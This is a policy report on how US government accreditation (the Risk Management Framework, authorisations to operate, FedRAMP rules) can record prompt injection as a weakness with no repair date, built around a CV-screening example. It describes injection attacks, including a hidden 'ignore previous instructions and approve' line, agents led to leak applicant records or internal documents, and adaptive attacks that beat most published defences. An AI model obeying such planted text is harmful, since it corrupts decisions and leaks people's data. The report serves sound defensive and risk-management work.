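# Accrediting AI systems whose vulnerabilities cannot be patched

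## What accreditation decides, and what prompt injection is

Accreditation is a government body's formal decision that an information system may operate, given the risks the body knows about. The US federal term is "authorization", and the decision takes the form of an authorisation to operate (ATO), a signed document that lets a system run under stated conditions, usually until a stated date. The authorising official, a senior manager, signs it and thereby accepts for the whole organisation the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once all the chosen safeguards are in place.

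Government bodies now want to run systems built on large language models, programs that generate text by predicting what comes next. These models are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone who can get text in front of the model can sometimes get it to follow instructions in that text, even when they contradict the instructions of the people who run it. Accreditation deals with most weaknesses by setting a date for their repair, but such a date is hard to set for prompt injection because it has no known patch.

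The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September, tells US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that the order keeps the existing legal definition of AI, so it covers the same technology. Giella also found both terms side by side on State and Energy Department pages. This report uses "AI" because most of the rules it discusses predate the order.

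### From a proposal to a signature

Suppose a US agency receives thousands of job applications and wants a language model to read each CV, score it against the vacancy and send the scores to a recruiter. The agency must take this screener through the Risk Management Framework before using it. The framework is a procedure from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops federal security standards. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) sets out the procedure, and a circular from the White House budget office requires agencies to follow it. The framework has seven steps: prepare, categorise, select, implement, assess, authorise and monitor.

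Most of the preparation happens before anyone looks at the screener. The agency assigns roles, decides how much risk it will tolerate in general, and draws an authorisation boundary around the parts that count as the system. If a vendor hosts the language model and the agency only sends it text, the agency may draw the boundary around ordinary software and leave the model outside. NIST tells agencies that rely on an outside provider in this way to make sure the provider gives them the information they need to judge the risk.

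The agency then categorises the system as low, moderate or high impact, according to how much harm would follow if the information in it leaked, changed or became unavailable. This impact level determines the starting set of safeguards. The screener holds home addresses and employment histories, so "low" would be hard to defend.

The agency selects safeguards, which NIST calls controls, by taking the standard set for that level and tailoring it. These sets come from a catalogue that covers information systems in general, and NIST is working on adjustments to it for AI, called overlays. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* lists planned overlays for language-model assistants, single agents and groups of agents.

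The agency implements the controls and records how it did so. Assessors then check whether each control is implemented correctly, operates as intended, and produces the desired outcome. The third check is difficult for systems that use a language model. A filter that looks for hidden instructions in CVs can pass the first two checks and still miss some of the instructions. The system owner, the manager responsible for building and running the screener, can attach a rebuttal to a finding, but the finding stays as written.

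The authorising official receives a package of documents about the screener. Its core is a security and privacy plan, the assessors' reports, and a list of weaknesses that still need fixing (the plan of action and milestones), often with a summary on top. Agencies add to this. At CMS, which runs the Medicare and Medicaid health programmes, the package also includes a risk assessment, a privacy impact assessment, a plan for keeping essential functions going during a disruption, and evidence that staff have rehearsed that plan. Half a dozen reviewers there go through the package before it reaches the chief information security officer and then the chief information officer, who signs.

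The official signs a comparatively short document. It contains the decision, the terms and conditions, an end date or review interval, and any events that would reopen the decision. The official can use the conditions to limit how the system is used, for example by allowing the screener only to produce scores and requiring a recruiter to read every CV it marks down. A CMS authorisation usually lasts three years. The official refuses authorisation when the risk is unacceptable and no immediate step would reduce it enough. If the system is already running, all activity then stops.

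After the official signs, the agency keeps testing the controls, records changes to the system and its surroundings, and reports to the official. If this monitoring is good enough, the official can drop the end date and review the risk at set intervals instead.

*Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a policy brief mainly about the US military, criticises the accreditation process as slow and duplicative. Carroll found no baseline figures on how long approvals take, so this complaint rests on practitioners' accounts. Carroll also argues that assessors rarely combine deep knowledge of the software, the threats to it, the mission and the framework itself, and that the result can be compliance theatre. This second complaint matters more for language models. An official who receives a tidy package on the CV screener would benefit from asking whether anyone who compiled it has ever attacked a language model.

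### The approval covers a use

The ATO process evaluates people, procedures and technology working together for a particular mission, so the same software needs a separate ATO when different staff use it for a different mission. Carroll says programme managers and contractors commonly misunderstand this. They see that a cloud service has a provisional authorisation, or that software is on an approved list, and assume it is cleared for their purpose too.

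Agencies can reuse one another's evidence. NIST allows an "authorization to use", in which one agency relies on the package another has assembled for a shared or cloud service. It also allows a "type authorization", in which one package covers identical copies of a system at many sites. In both cases, an official at the receiving agency or site still has to accept the risk of running the system there, with that agency's or site's information in it.

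This arrangement makes sense for language models. An agency might use the same model to summarise published regulations in one office and score job applicants in another. An attacker who subverts the first system can corrupt a summary of public text, while one who subverts the second can influence who is interviewed. The model has the same weakness in both cases, so approving the model alone would settle very little about either use. The arrangement also restricts later extensions of the screener. CMS treats a change in how a system handles information as major if it is likely to affect security substantively, and a major change requires a fresh assessment and a new authorisation. Giving the screener access to the agency's email would presumably qualify.

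### Four responses to a risk

Once the official knows the risks, they can avoid, mitigate, transfer or accept each one, according to CMS.

Avoiding a risk means giving up the activity that creates it. The agency could keep the model from seeing any document written by an outsider, but for a CV screener that means dropping the project. Mitigating a risk means keeping the activity and adding safeguards, such as a recruiter who rereads low-scoring CVs, until the risk is tolerable. Transferring a risk means shifting it to another party through insurance, outsourcing or a contract. This has limits in government. A contract can make the vendor pay for a breach, but the applicants' data will still have leaked, and NIST holds that an agency using someone else's service remains accountable for the risks to its own operations and to individuals. Accepting a risk means running the system with it and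 recording that decision, which only the authorising official may make.

CMS describes acceptance as the choice for cases where mitigating a risk would cost more than the harm it could do. That rule is reasonable for a weakness the agency could pay to fix, but it offers little help with one that no amount of money would fix. NIST's (2021) FAQ on the authorise step addresses such weaknesses more closely. It allows an organisation to accept risks it cannot fully mitigate, and advises using compensating controls (safeguards that replace a required one the organisation cannot apply) to reduce their likelihood and impact. It also says to record and monitor the risks.

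So the framework does allow for risks that remain. CMS's two examples of residual risk are a malicious insider and a cyberattack that nobody yet knows about. Prompt injection is a more unusual case because it is widely known in advance and takes no more skill to try than writing a CV.

### How prompt injection works

Recruitment is the standard example. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, describes a system much like the screener. The developer instructs the model to score whether a CV meets the requirements. The software adds the applicant's CV to that instruction and sends both to the model as one piece of text, the prompt. One applicant has hidden a line in the CV, perhaps in white text on a white page, telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV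 for interview. If the attack works, the model follows text that the developer meant as data, and the recruiter sees the applicant rated as a strong candidate.

This is the indirect form of prompt injection. The attacker has no access to the system and only writes something that the system will later read, such as a CV, an email or a web page. In the direct form, the attacker is the user and types the instruction into the model's input, as when a member of the public tells an agency's help chatbot to disregard its rules. An agency has some familiar defences against the direct form, such as controlling who may log in and recording what they type. These help much less against the indirect form. In the CV example, the user is an honest recruiter and the hostile text arrives in an ordinary job application.

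The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. According to David C, developers err by joining their own instructions and untrusted text in a single prompt and then treating the model's answer as if a firm boundary had separated the two. The model has no such boundary. It predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. For this reason, David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated.

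### Confused deputies and agents

Security engineers have long called a program a "confused deputy" when someone without its privileges tricks it into using them on their behalf. For example, a clerk with the key to an archive might fetch a file for someone without a key because a forged note asked for it. David C recommends thinking of prompt injection in these terms, with the reservation that engineers can cure a classical confused deputy, whereas a language model is "inherently confusable". The people who build on it therefore have to work on reducing the likelihood of a successful attack and the damage it can do.

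The possible damage depends on what the deputy can do. The screener described so far can only return a score. A hidden line can distort the scores, so that an unsuitable applicant gets an interview and a better one may not. That is unfair, and in government hiring it may be unlawful, but the damage is limited to the shortlist, and a recruiter who reads the CVs may catch it.

Now suppose the agency also lets the screener look up earlier applications in the personnel database and email candidates to arrange interviews. This makes the screener an agent, a language model that can call tools to take actions as well as answer questions. The hidden line could now be an instruction to fetch other applicants' records and email them to an outside address, and every step would use access the agency had granted.

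David C estimates the impact by imagining the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools as the model. In the first screener, that is a few bad scores, while in the agent it is a leak of every record that the database tool can reach, although the model and its weakness are the same in both. David C adds that if a system's security cannot tolerate the risk that remains after careful design, it may not be a good use for a language model at all, and an accreditor would call deciding not to use one there avoidance.

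### A finding without a repair date

Much of the framework applies to the agent as usual. The difficulty starts when the assessors report that the model will sometimes obey instructions hidden in a CV. Such a finding normally goes into the plan of action and milestones, in which NIST expects scheduled completion dates and CMS expects a responsible person and a target date for each finding. This works well for an unpatched server. Somebody installs the update by the end of the month, an assessor confirms it, and the finding closes.

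For prompt injection, the agency can name a responsible person and set dates for particular measures, such as installing a filter or removing the email tool. It cannot honestly set a date for eliminating the weakness itself, because any date would be a guess about research the agency does not control. Under the framework, the plan needs no entry for a deficiency that the authorising official accepts as residual risk. The finding then stays in the assessment report without a deadline, and the case for running the system depends on the official's judgement that the risk is tolerable.

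## Establishing that the weakness cannot be closed

An official who accepts prompt injection as a residual risk with no repair date is relying on the claim that no repair exists. Someone should check that claim before the official signs. Vendors have an interest in it because it frees them from a deadline to fix the flaw. Wrongly expecting a repair is probably the worse mistake, though. An agency that expects one next year will treat its other safeguards as temporary, and it may connect the CV screener to the personnel database without waiting for the repair.

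A permanent vulnerability is a known weakness that no available patch, setting or retraining removes. An agency can reduce only the likelihood that it is exploited and the consequences if it is. Because new fixes can become available, a weakness that is permanent this year may not be permanent later. The accreditor therefore needs to know why the weakness was labelled permanent and what would change that label.

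### Why SQL injection has a cure

The best reason to expect a fix is that security engineers have already fixed a problem that looks very similar, SQL injection. Programs use the language SQL to query databases. Suppose a website asks a visitor for a surname and pastes the answer into a line of SQL. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can change what the line does, and in bad cases can read or alter the whole database. The attack is nearly 30 years old. David C puts its peak at around 2010 and says that after a decade of breaches and better defaults it is now rare in websites.

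Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The programmer first gives the database the structure of the query, with a gap for the surname. The database fixes that structure before putting the visitor's text into the gap as a value, so nothing the visitor types can become a command. As *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out, engineers beat SQL injection by removing the need to recognise malicious queries, not by getting better at recognising them.

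David C's argument that prompt injection is different goes like this:

1. In a database, instructions and data are different kinds of thing. The engine carries out instructions, and it stores data or uses it in a query.
2. Because the machine already handles the two differently, engineers can enforce the difference. The same holds for other old flaws of this family. Some ARM processors, for example, tag each piece of memory with its purpose and refuse to use it for anything else.
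3. A language model, which only predicts the next token, has no such difference inside it.
4. The usual defences (detecting attacks, training the model to rank instructions above data, marking which text is data) therefore lay a distinction over a technology that does not contain it.
5. So prompt injection may never have a cure of the kind that SQL injection has.

Ordinary language makes the problem harder because, unlike SQL, it has no grammar that separates a command from a value. "Please forward this to payroll" may be a request in one email and a quotation in the next. *Adaptive Evaluation* adds that developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear, which is much of what makes the models useful.

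The NCSC has become more pessimistic about whether prompt injection can be fixed. Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025) reports that two years earlier the centre had suggested prompt injection might be the "SQL injection of the future". The NCSC meant this as a warning, but SQL injection turned out to be fixable.

### What the argument proves

The first four steps describe how current models work, and they are hard to dispute. They show that nothing in the model guarantees that it will treat a CV as data, but not that attacks must succeed often. A model can learn to give the text of a CV less authority than the developer's instruction, and current models mostly do. But this learned tendency holds only for most inputs, whereas the protection from a parameterised query holds for all of them. The difference matters a great deal for security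 because the attacker chooses the input.

The fifth step is a forecast that depends on future models resembling today's. David C writes that there is "a good chance" of no proper mitigation.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (June 2026) supports part of the forecast by proving mathematically that perfect prevention is impossible for a broad class of models. These models convert all text, whoever wrote it, into the same kind of lists of numbers (embeddings), and nothing enforces a separation between control and data. The proof has three parts. First, the model cannot reliably distinguish the developer's words from the applicant's, because both share one representation. Second, attention, the mechanism by which each part of a text affects how the model processes the rest, carries the applicant's words into the computation that determines what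 the model does next. Third, training can cover only a finite number of examples, but the same instruction has infinitely many phrasings, so no amount of training can certify that the model treats them all alike.

An accreditor should read the theorem narrowly. It rules out an attack success rate of exactly zero but allows one of one in a million. It also doesn't apply to architectures that enforce the separation. So it supports replacing "may never" with "cannot, as long as developers build models this way". *Inseparability* draws a hopeful comparison with buffer overflows, in which an attacker's data spills into memory that controls a program. Engineers contained those with decades of layered defences and eventually with programming languages that prevent most of them.

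### Architectures that claim to separate

Researchers are trying to build the missing boundary between instructions and data. *ResumeShield* (2026), a study of injection in CV screening, lists several attempts. Structured queries reserve special tokens for the system's designer and train the model to follow only the instructions in the designer's channel. Instructional segment embeddings encode the privilege level of each piece of text in the numbers that represent it. Other work separates instructions from data in the model's architecture, and one approach trains a model for a single task until it loses its general tendency to follow instructions.

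This last idea has some appeal for a screener, which only needs to produce scores. It would remove the general instruction-following that prompt injection exploits, though the screener could still be fooled, since classifiers can be misled too.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) still lists the separation of instructions and data as an open problem, and identifies the difficulty as making the labels that distinguish them effective "rather than merely decorative". A developer can mark a passage as untrusted at every level of the model, but the mark achieves nothing unless the model's behaviour reliably depends on it.

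*ResumeShield* calls separation by training the strongest evidence available that the idea works, but notes that a team using a model hosted by someone else cannot do the training. Most agencies that buy access to a commercial model will be in that position, so they will have a fix only when the vendor ships one.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) put twelve published defences, including structured queries, through much harder tests than their designers had. The team included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Ten of the defences mainly address prompt injection, and the other two mainly address jailbreaks, in which the user tries to persuade the model to break its own rules.

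The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, meaning that almost none of the attempts in their tests achieved the attacker's goal. Nasr and colleagues thought these tests were too easy. Some designers had replayed a fixed collection of known attacks, and others had run generic automated attacks that took no account of the defence. A real attacker who meets an obstacle tries something else. So the team used plenty of computing power to attack each defence with methods that adjust to it, and also ran an online competition with more than 500 human participants.

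The table gives the results of the automated attacks on the ten injection defences.

| Defence | How it works | Result of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Above 95% success |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| StruQ (structured queries) | Trains the model to obey one channel only | Success in every case tested |
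| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate detectors screen the text | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Separate detector screens the text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret dummy task | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the model again with a neutral request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

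Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as little as 1% of the fixed attacks in a public benchmark of agent tasks, and MetaSecAlign's reported rate was 2%. An accreditor who saw only those figures would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

The human attackers did even better than the automated search. On a subset of scenarios that both attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. The participants found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting alone.

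These percentages do not transfer directly to an agency's system. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous resources because they were testing whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. Against the detectors, the attacker also saw the detector's confidence score after each try. A job applicant who uploads one CV and hears nothing for six weeks gets no such feedback, though an applicant with access to a similar model could practise on it. The models date from 2025 or earlier. The test set-ups differ between defences, and the team warns against ranking the defences by these numbers. The team also grants that detectors take few resources to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

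The study shows that a defence can have a low attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks and still fail almost completely against an attacker who adapts. Nasr and colleagues go further and say that no experiment can prove a defence robust. The most a good tester can do is try hard to break the defence and fail. Test results alone can therefore never establish that the weakness has closed, and an accreditor who hopes to record a closure will also need some other kind of argument.

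The study does not examine defences that use ordinary code to limit what the system can do after the model has been fooled. All ten injection defences it covers depend on a model, either the main one or a detector, responding correctly to hostile text.

### What the developers say

OpenAI has made the plainest statement of any large developer. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about a web-browsing agent, says that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to scams aimed at people. It also says that the nature of the problem makes deterministic guarantees, which hold every time, "challenging".

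The same post describes partial repairs. OpenAI trained a model to find attacks on its browser agent, and it trains new versions of the agent against those attacks before shipping them to users. In one attack the model found, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, and an email in the inbox misled the agent into sending the user's resignation to the chief executive. A vendor can therefore truthfully tell an agency that it has patched a prompt injection attack, perhaps dozens of them, while the weakness that allows the next one remains. An accreditor should ask whether a vendor that says "fixed" means the particular attack or the underlying weakness.

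By 2026 OpenAI was relying more on the comparison with human gullibility. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering more than crude orders to ignore previous instructions. Nasr and colleagues similarly found that many of the texts that got past the detectors were not obviously hostile. This complicates the hope for a parameterised query for language. Even if a perfect boundary stopped a CV from giving the model orders, the CV could still contain a plausible lie, and in running text the two are often hard to tell apart.

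The Decoder, a technology news site, calls the flaw unsolved despite many attempts, but objects to comparing it with scams. It argues that organisations can train people to spot a fraud, whereas a technical flaw is the developer's job to fix, and that treating the two alike shifts responsibility onto users. The objection is fair about responsibility, since the recruiter in the CV example never sees the white text and could not be trained to notice it, but it does not affect whether a fix exists.

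OpenAI's products, like its statements, suggest that it does not expect to fix the weakness soon. eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection* reports that the company introduced a Lockdown Mode in February 2026 that limits or switches off risky features such as web browsing. A developer that expected to fix the model soon would have less reason to offer a mode with reduced features.

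For Anthropic and Google, the clearest evidence is in papers their researchers co-wrote. *The Attacker Moves Second*, which has co-authors from both companies, concludes that tests cannot prove a defence robust. Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich also wrote what David C calls one of the first major publications on mitigating prompt injection through design. Their system, CaMeL, limits the damage a successful injection can do and does not rely on the model to resist it.

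All of these statements come from parties with a stake in the matter. Admitting that the weakness is permanent hurts sales of agents, which makes the admission more credible, but it also lowers what customers can demand. The admission deserves weight mainly because the technical arguments independently reach the same conclusion.

### The rates in the 2026 system cards

A developer's system card, the safety document it publishes with a new model, now often includes injection results. They have improved quickly.

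OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the share of indirect injection attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which cut the failure rate to about an eighteenth of its earlier level. For direct attacks, the share resisted is 99.99%. OpenAI dropped two of its older injection tests because recent models had saturated them, meaning that nearly every model now passes. On a set of 1,810 attacks curated by Gray Swan, which tests AI systems against attack, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

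The choice of model within a family matters too. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) also reports that Sol, Astra's sibling, matches Astra's 99.99% on direct attacks. If the two indirect tests are the same, Sol fails more than thirteen times as often as Astra on indirect attacks, and an agency that relied on Astra's score when buying Sol would underestimate its failure rate.

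Anthropic's models show a similar trend. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed the system card for Mythos 5 and the related model Fable 5, cites a 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks on Fable 5 in coding tasks, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's February card for Opus 4.6 shows how much such a figure depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that attacks on the model in a constrained coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. A reader who saw only the coding result might have concluded that the weakness was closed, even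 though persistent attackers could usually still break the model through the graphical interface.

The caution that Nasr and colleagues recommend also applies to the newer numbers. Gray Swan's 1,810 attacks are a fixed set from competitions held in the first months of 2026, before Astra's release, so nobody had adapted them to Astra. OpenAI's internal test uses its automated attacker, GPT-Red, and OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra. A high score on that test is good evidence that Astra resists attackers like GPT-Red, but weaker evidence that it resists a patient human who attacks differently.

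Gains can also reverse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that OpenAI reported regressions in jailbreak resistance in its November card for the next version. Jailbreaks differ from prompt injection, but developers build resistance to both largely through training, and a later round of training may undo the gains from an earlier one.

### The case against the label

A sceptic could fairly say that the word "permanent" makes the weakness sound worse than it is. If failures can fall to an eighteenth from one generation to the next, a few more such improvements would make successful attacks very rare, and the theorem that they can't be eliminated would matter little. Governments employ people, who can always be deceived, and manage the risk by supervising them and limiting what each may do. Prompt injection could become a tolerable risk of the same kind.

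The sceptic may well be right about where the rates are heading, but that argument concerns the size of the risk. An accreditor has to consider separately whether a repair is coming, since a permanent weakness can be a small one. The human comparison also makes the model look somewhat safer than it is. A fraudster who fools one clerk has to start again with the next, while an attack that works on one copy of a model will often work on every other copy, at any hour and with almost no extra effort.

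Another objection is that whole-system designs such as CaMeL can make some harmful actions impossible whatever the model outputs, because ordinary code outside the model decides which actions are allowed. *Adaptive Evaluation* even says that control and data must be separated outside the model because they cannot be separated inside it.

But the guarantee covers only actions, and the model is still as easy to fool as before. In the version of the screener that can send email, such a design could make it impossible to send applicants' records to an outside address. It could not protect the score from manipulation, because the model has to read the CV, including the hostile line, to produce the score. Limits on actions do not fix the central weakness when the system's whole output is the model's judgement of untrusted text.

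### A test for permanence

The survey of vulnerabilities gives a usable description of success. A mature solution would let a model read untrusted content for information while preventing that content from changing its goals, permissions or tool policies. "Awaiting a fix" claims less than that. It means that there are grounds for expecting such a solution in this system by some date. An accreditor could ask for four things before using the phrase:

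1. The developer can describe a mechanism that keeps untrusted text from acting as an instruction whatever the text says, and can name the assumption of the impossibility proof that the model no longer meets.
2. The mechanism protects the output that the agency relies on, as well as the tools the system can call.
3. Skilled people who did not build it, who know how it works and have had ample time and computing power, have tried to break it and failed.
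4. Whoever controls the model has committed to a date for putting the mechanism into the version that the agency runs.

The first condition requires a reason that covers every input, because no test can. The third is included because such reasons can be wrong. There was a sensible explanation of why structured queries should work, but adaptive attacks still succeeded in every case tested. The fourth is meant for an agency that rents its model and cannot retrain it.

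A falling attack success rate meets none of these conditions, and neither does a patch for a particular attack, a perfect score on a public benchmark or a vendor's assurance that the next version will be better. Each may be a good reason to run the system with more confidence, but none provides a date to record for closing the weakness.

By this test, the CV screener's weakness is still permanent as of December 2026. GPT-6 Astra's excellent figures come from training, which cannot satisfy the first condition. CaMeL comes closest to satisfying it, by working outside the model, but fails the second condition wherever the agency relies on a score. Architectures that build separation into the model are the most likely to change this result, but they would have to withstand determined attack and then be available in a product agencies can buy.

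The accreditor should write down which condition fails, because the remedy differs. If only the fourth fails, the agency has a procurement problem and can press the vendor or change suppliers. If the first fails, no contract will help, and the agency has to plan for the weakness to last as long as the system does.

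## Recording a weakness that has no repair date

Once an agency has concluded that nobody can repair its CV screener's weakness, it has to record that conclusion. Where it does so affects who will see the weakness later and whether anyone has to act on it. US rules offer several places, but most of them suit a flaw that someone is due to fix.

### The plan of action and milestones

The usual place to record a weakness with no repair date is the plan of action and milestones, which control CA-5 in NIST's catalogue requires agencies to keep. According to Open Security Architecture, a website that reproduces the catalogue, the plan covers work to correct the weaknesses assessors noted and "to reduce or eliminate known vulnerabilities". The word "reduce" lets an agency enter work that will make injection rarer or less harmful without promising to end it.

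Agencies' own procedures can be stricter. CMS gives every weakness a completion date, counted from the day someone identified it: 15 days for a critical weakness, 30 for high, 90 for moderate and 365 for low. Once CMS reports the weakness to the White House budget office, nobody may change that date. If the date passes, the status becomes "Delayed", and staff add a justification and a new estimate. CMS also sends its parent department an explanation for each delay.

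Suppose assessors find the screener's weakness on 1 March and rate it high. The entry falls due on 31 March and becomes "Delayed" the next day. Staff then have to guess a new date, and another when that one passes. Anyone reading the list would conclude that somebody had fallen behind on the repair, when nobody knows how to fix the weakness. After a few years, reviewers will probably stop reading the justifications, including those for servers that somebody forgot to patch.

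An entry can also close when it shouldn't. When a penetration test (an authorised attack on the system) finds a weakness, the CMS testers close the entry after a successful re-test. But the vendor may have trained the model against the testers' hostile CVs in the meantime, so those CVs fail and the entry closes while a CV with different wording still gets through. CMS guards against this by requiring staff to find the root cause of each weakness rather than just treat a symptom. For injection, the root cause is that the model has no boundary between instructions and data, and the agency cannot add one.

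The remaining option is to accept the risk. CMS says that "in rare cases" the business owner may ask the authorising official or the chief information officer to do so. Staff who cannot produce a timely plan may also request acceptance until someone can remediate the vulnerability, which assumes that remediation will eventually be possible. CMS records these decisions under a separate tab of its tracking tool and reviews them at least once a year.

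### Does an accepted risk need an entry?

Control RA-7 covers how an organisation responds to a risk. According to the accompanying discussion in Open Security Architecture's *RA-07 Risk Response*, the organisation chooses its response before creating any entry in the plan. It creates an entry if it chooses to mitigate the risk but cannot finish immediately, and needs none if it can. The discussion lists accepting the risk as a possible response, but calls for an entry only when mitigation is unfinished. This matches the Risk Management Framework's own rule on residual risk.

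An accepted weakness can therefore drop off the plan, which agencies must report on to the White House budget office. An agency could run twenty systems with language models, accept prompt injection in all of them, and have no open injection entries to report. The weakness would still appear in twenty assessment reports and twenty acceptance records, but fewer people read those documents, and nobody outside the agency is likely to count the entries.

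This arrangement is reasonable for a weakness whose risk stays roughly constant after acceptance, because an entry that nobody intends to work on clutters a plan of action. But the risk from prompt injection changes whenever the vendor replaces the model, someone connects a new tool or attackers find a better technique.

An agency will usually mitigate part of the risk and accept the rest. It might install a filter by May, remove the email tool by June, and ask the official to accept what remains. Each measure gets a dated entry that closes on completion. After the last one closes in June, the official would see no open entries for prompt injection, although the model can still be fooled and the remaining risk is ongoing.

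### FedRAMP's older exceptions

Agencies that rent a language model depend on the vendor's records as well as their own. For cloud services, those records follow the rules of FedRAMP, the US programme that certifies such services for federal agencies. FedRAMP now keeps its *Plan of Action and Milestones (POA&M)* only for reference while it moves to new rules. The document gave providers 30 days to remediate critical and high risks, 90 days for moderate ones and 180 days for low ones. It also offered three ways to handle a finding that did not fit these deadlines.

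A risk adjustment lowers the rating of a finding. The provider describes the compensating controls or other factors that make exploitation less likely or less harmful. For an assistant that can only summarise public text, a lower rating could be accurate. But the adjustment only extends the deadline for a fix from 30 days to 90 or 180, and the assistant will still be vulnerable to prompt injection when any of those deadlines passes.

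An operational requirement covers a finding that the provider cannot remediate, often because a fix would stop the system working as intended or because a vendor has said it will not offer one. Prompt injection fits this description well, since a language model that ignored instructions in text would be of little use. FedRAMP would not approve an operational requirement for a high-risk vulnerability, so the provider first had to reduce the risk. After approval, the finding stayed on the open list, and the provider had to reassess it periodically. FedRAMP's *Continuous Monitoring Playbook* makes the agency's authorising official responsible for approving deviation requests, the programme's name for requests to treat a finding differently, including as an operational requirement. Of the older mechanisms, this one is probably the best suited to a permanent vulnerability, because it keeps the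 weakness visible without implying that a repair is coming.

A provider has a vendor dependency when it is waiting for another company's patch. FedRAMP did not count this as a deviation request and required no approval. The provider had to reduce a high risk to moderate within 30 days and then ask the vendor about the patch at least once a month. A company that builds an assistant on someone else's model would be tempted to use this category. For as long as the service exists, it could ask the model's developer every month, receive a truthful reply that work on injection continues, and file the reply as evidence, without any official ever deciding to accept the risk. The category suits an attack that the developer has promised to block in the next release, but not the underlying weakness to injection.

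### The 2026 rules

FedRAMP launched its Consolidated Rules for 2026 on 24 June. The parts on vulnerabilities become mandatory on 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026) had planned to require them from June 2027, but brought the date forward after a directive from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which sets binding security rules for civilian agencies. Until 7 March 2027, a provider that isn't ready can keep its certification under a corrective action plan, which FedRAMP will tell every agency about. After that date, FedRAMP will revoke the certification of any service that does not follow the rules.

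FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) distinguishes remediation, which eliminates a vulnerability entirely, from mitigation, which reduces its risk and impact. A provider that can do neither in full should mitigate the vulnerability partially, and keep doing so "promptly, progressively, and persistently". The rules therefore cover permanent vulnerabilities, which providers should keep working to mitigate.

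The provider's record is separate from the agency's plan. FedRAMP tells agencies not to ask providers to turn their vulnerability lists into plans of action and milestones, because an agency is responsible for the plan when it is responsible for the action. Agencies may use the provider's information when they have an action to take "or a risk to accept". This is broader than RA-7, which does not call for a plan entry when a risk is accepted. Whether the agency records an accepted risk in its plan depends on its own policy.

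### Applying the definitions to a web-reading assistant

Several agencies might use a cloud assistant that answers staff questions by searching the public web and reading the pages it finds. It can also search each agency's internal documents. An attacker publishes a page with hidden instructions for the assistant to copy passages from those documents into a web address and open it, which would send the passages to the attacker's server.

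FedRAMP (2026) uses the US legal definition of a vulnerability, which covers any attribute of hardware, software, process or procedure that could help someone defeat the controls protecting a system or its information. The assistant's tendency to follow planted text meets this definition, even though no catalogue lists it. FedRAMP notes that its earlier guidance concentrated on catalogued flaws and did not address other kinds. Providers must now look for all kinds and treat a failure of their own detection process as another vulnerability.

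The vulnerability is also internet-reachable, a term for any weakness that a payload from the public internet might trigger, even if the vulnerable part has no direct connection. Here the payload is the planted page. The term would still apply if the model were on a private network, as long as web text reached it.

Under FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026), a vulnerability no longer counts as internet-reachable if the provider filters, sanitises or otherwise deflects the triggering payloads before the vulnerable part processes them. FedRAMP's example of an internet-reachable flaw is SQL injection, where such prevention can be complete. A provider might install a prompt-injection detector and claim the same exemption, although Nasr and colleagues usually got past the detectors they tested. An accreditor has good grounds to reject the claim, because a filter that stops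 most payloads is only a partial mitigation. The definition covers anything that *might* be triggered from the internet, and FedRAMP grants the exemption only once "prevention is in place".

A vulnerability is likely exploitable when the provider has not fully mitigated it, a likely attacker can reach it, and an attacker who knows about it would likely cause harm by exploiting it. Anyone can publish a web page, so a likely attacker can clearly reach the assistant. Whether they would likely cause harm is open to argument, since FedRAMP defines "likely" only as a reasonable degree of probability in context. A provider could cite the high resistance rates in recent system cards to argue that harm is unlikely. But FedRAMP also requires providers to assume that attackers can automate exploitation unless there is evidence to the contrary. An attacker who succeeds only once in 500 tries can automate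 those tries, so the vulnerability should normally count as likely exploitable.

Most measures that providers take against injection, such as better training, adding a detector or removing a tool, leave a partially mitigated vulnerability. They reduce the likelihood or impact of exploitation, but the risk remains.

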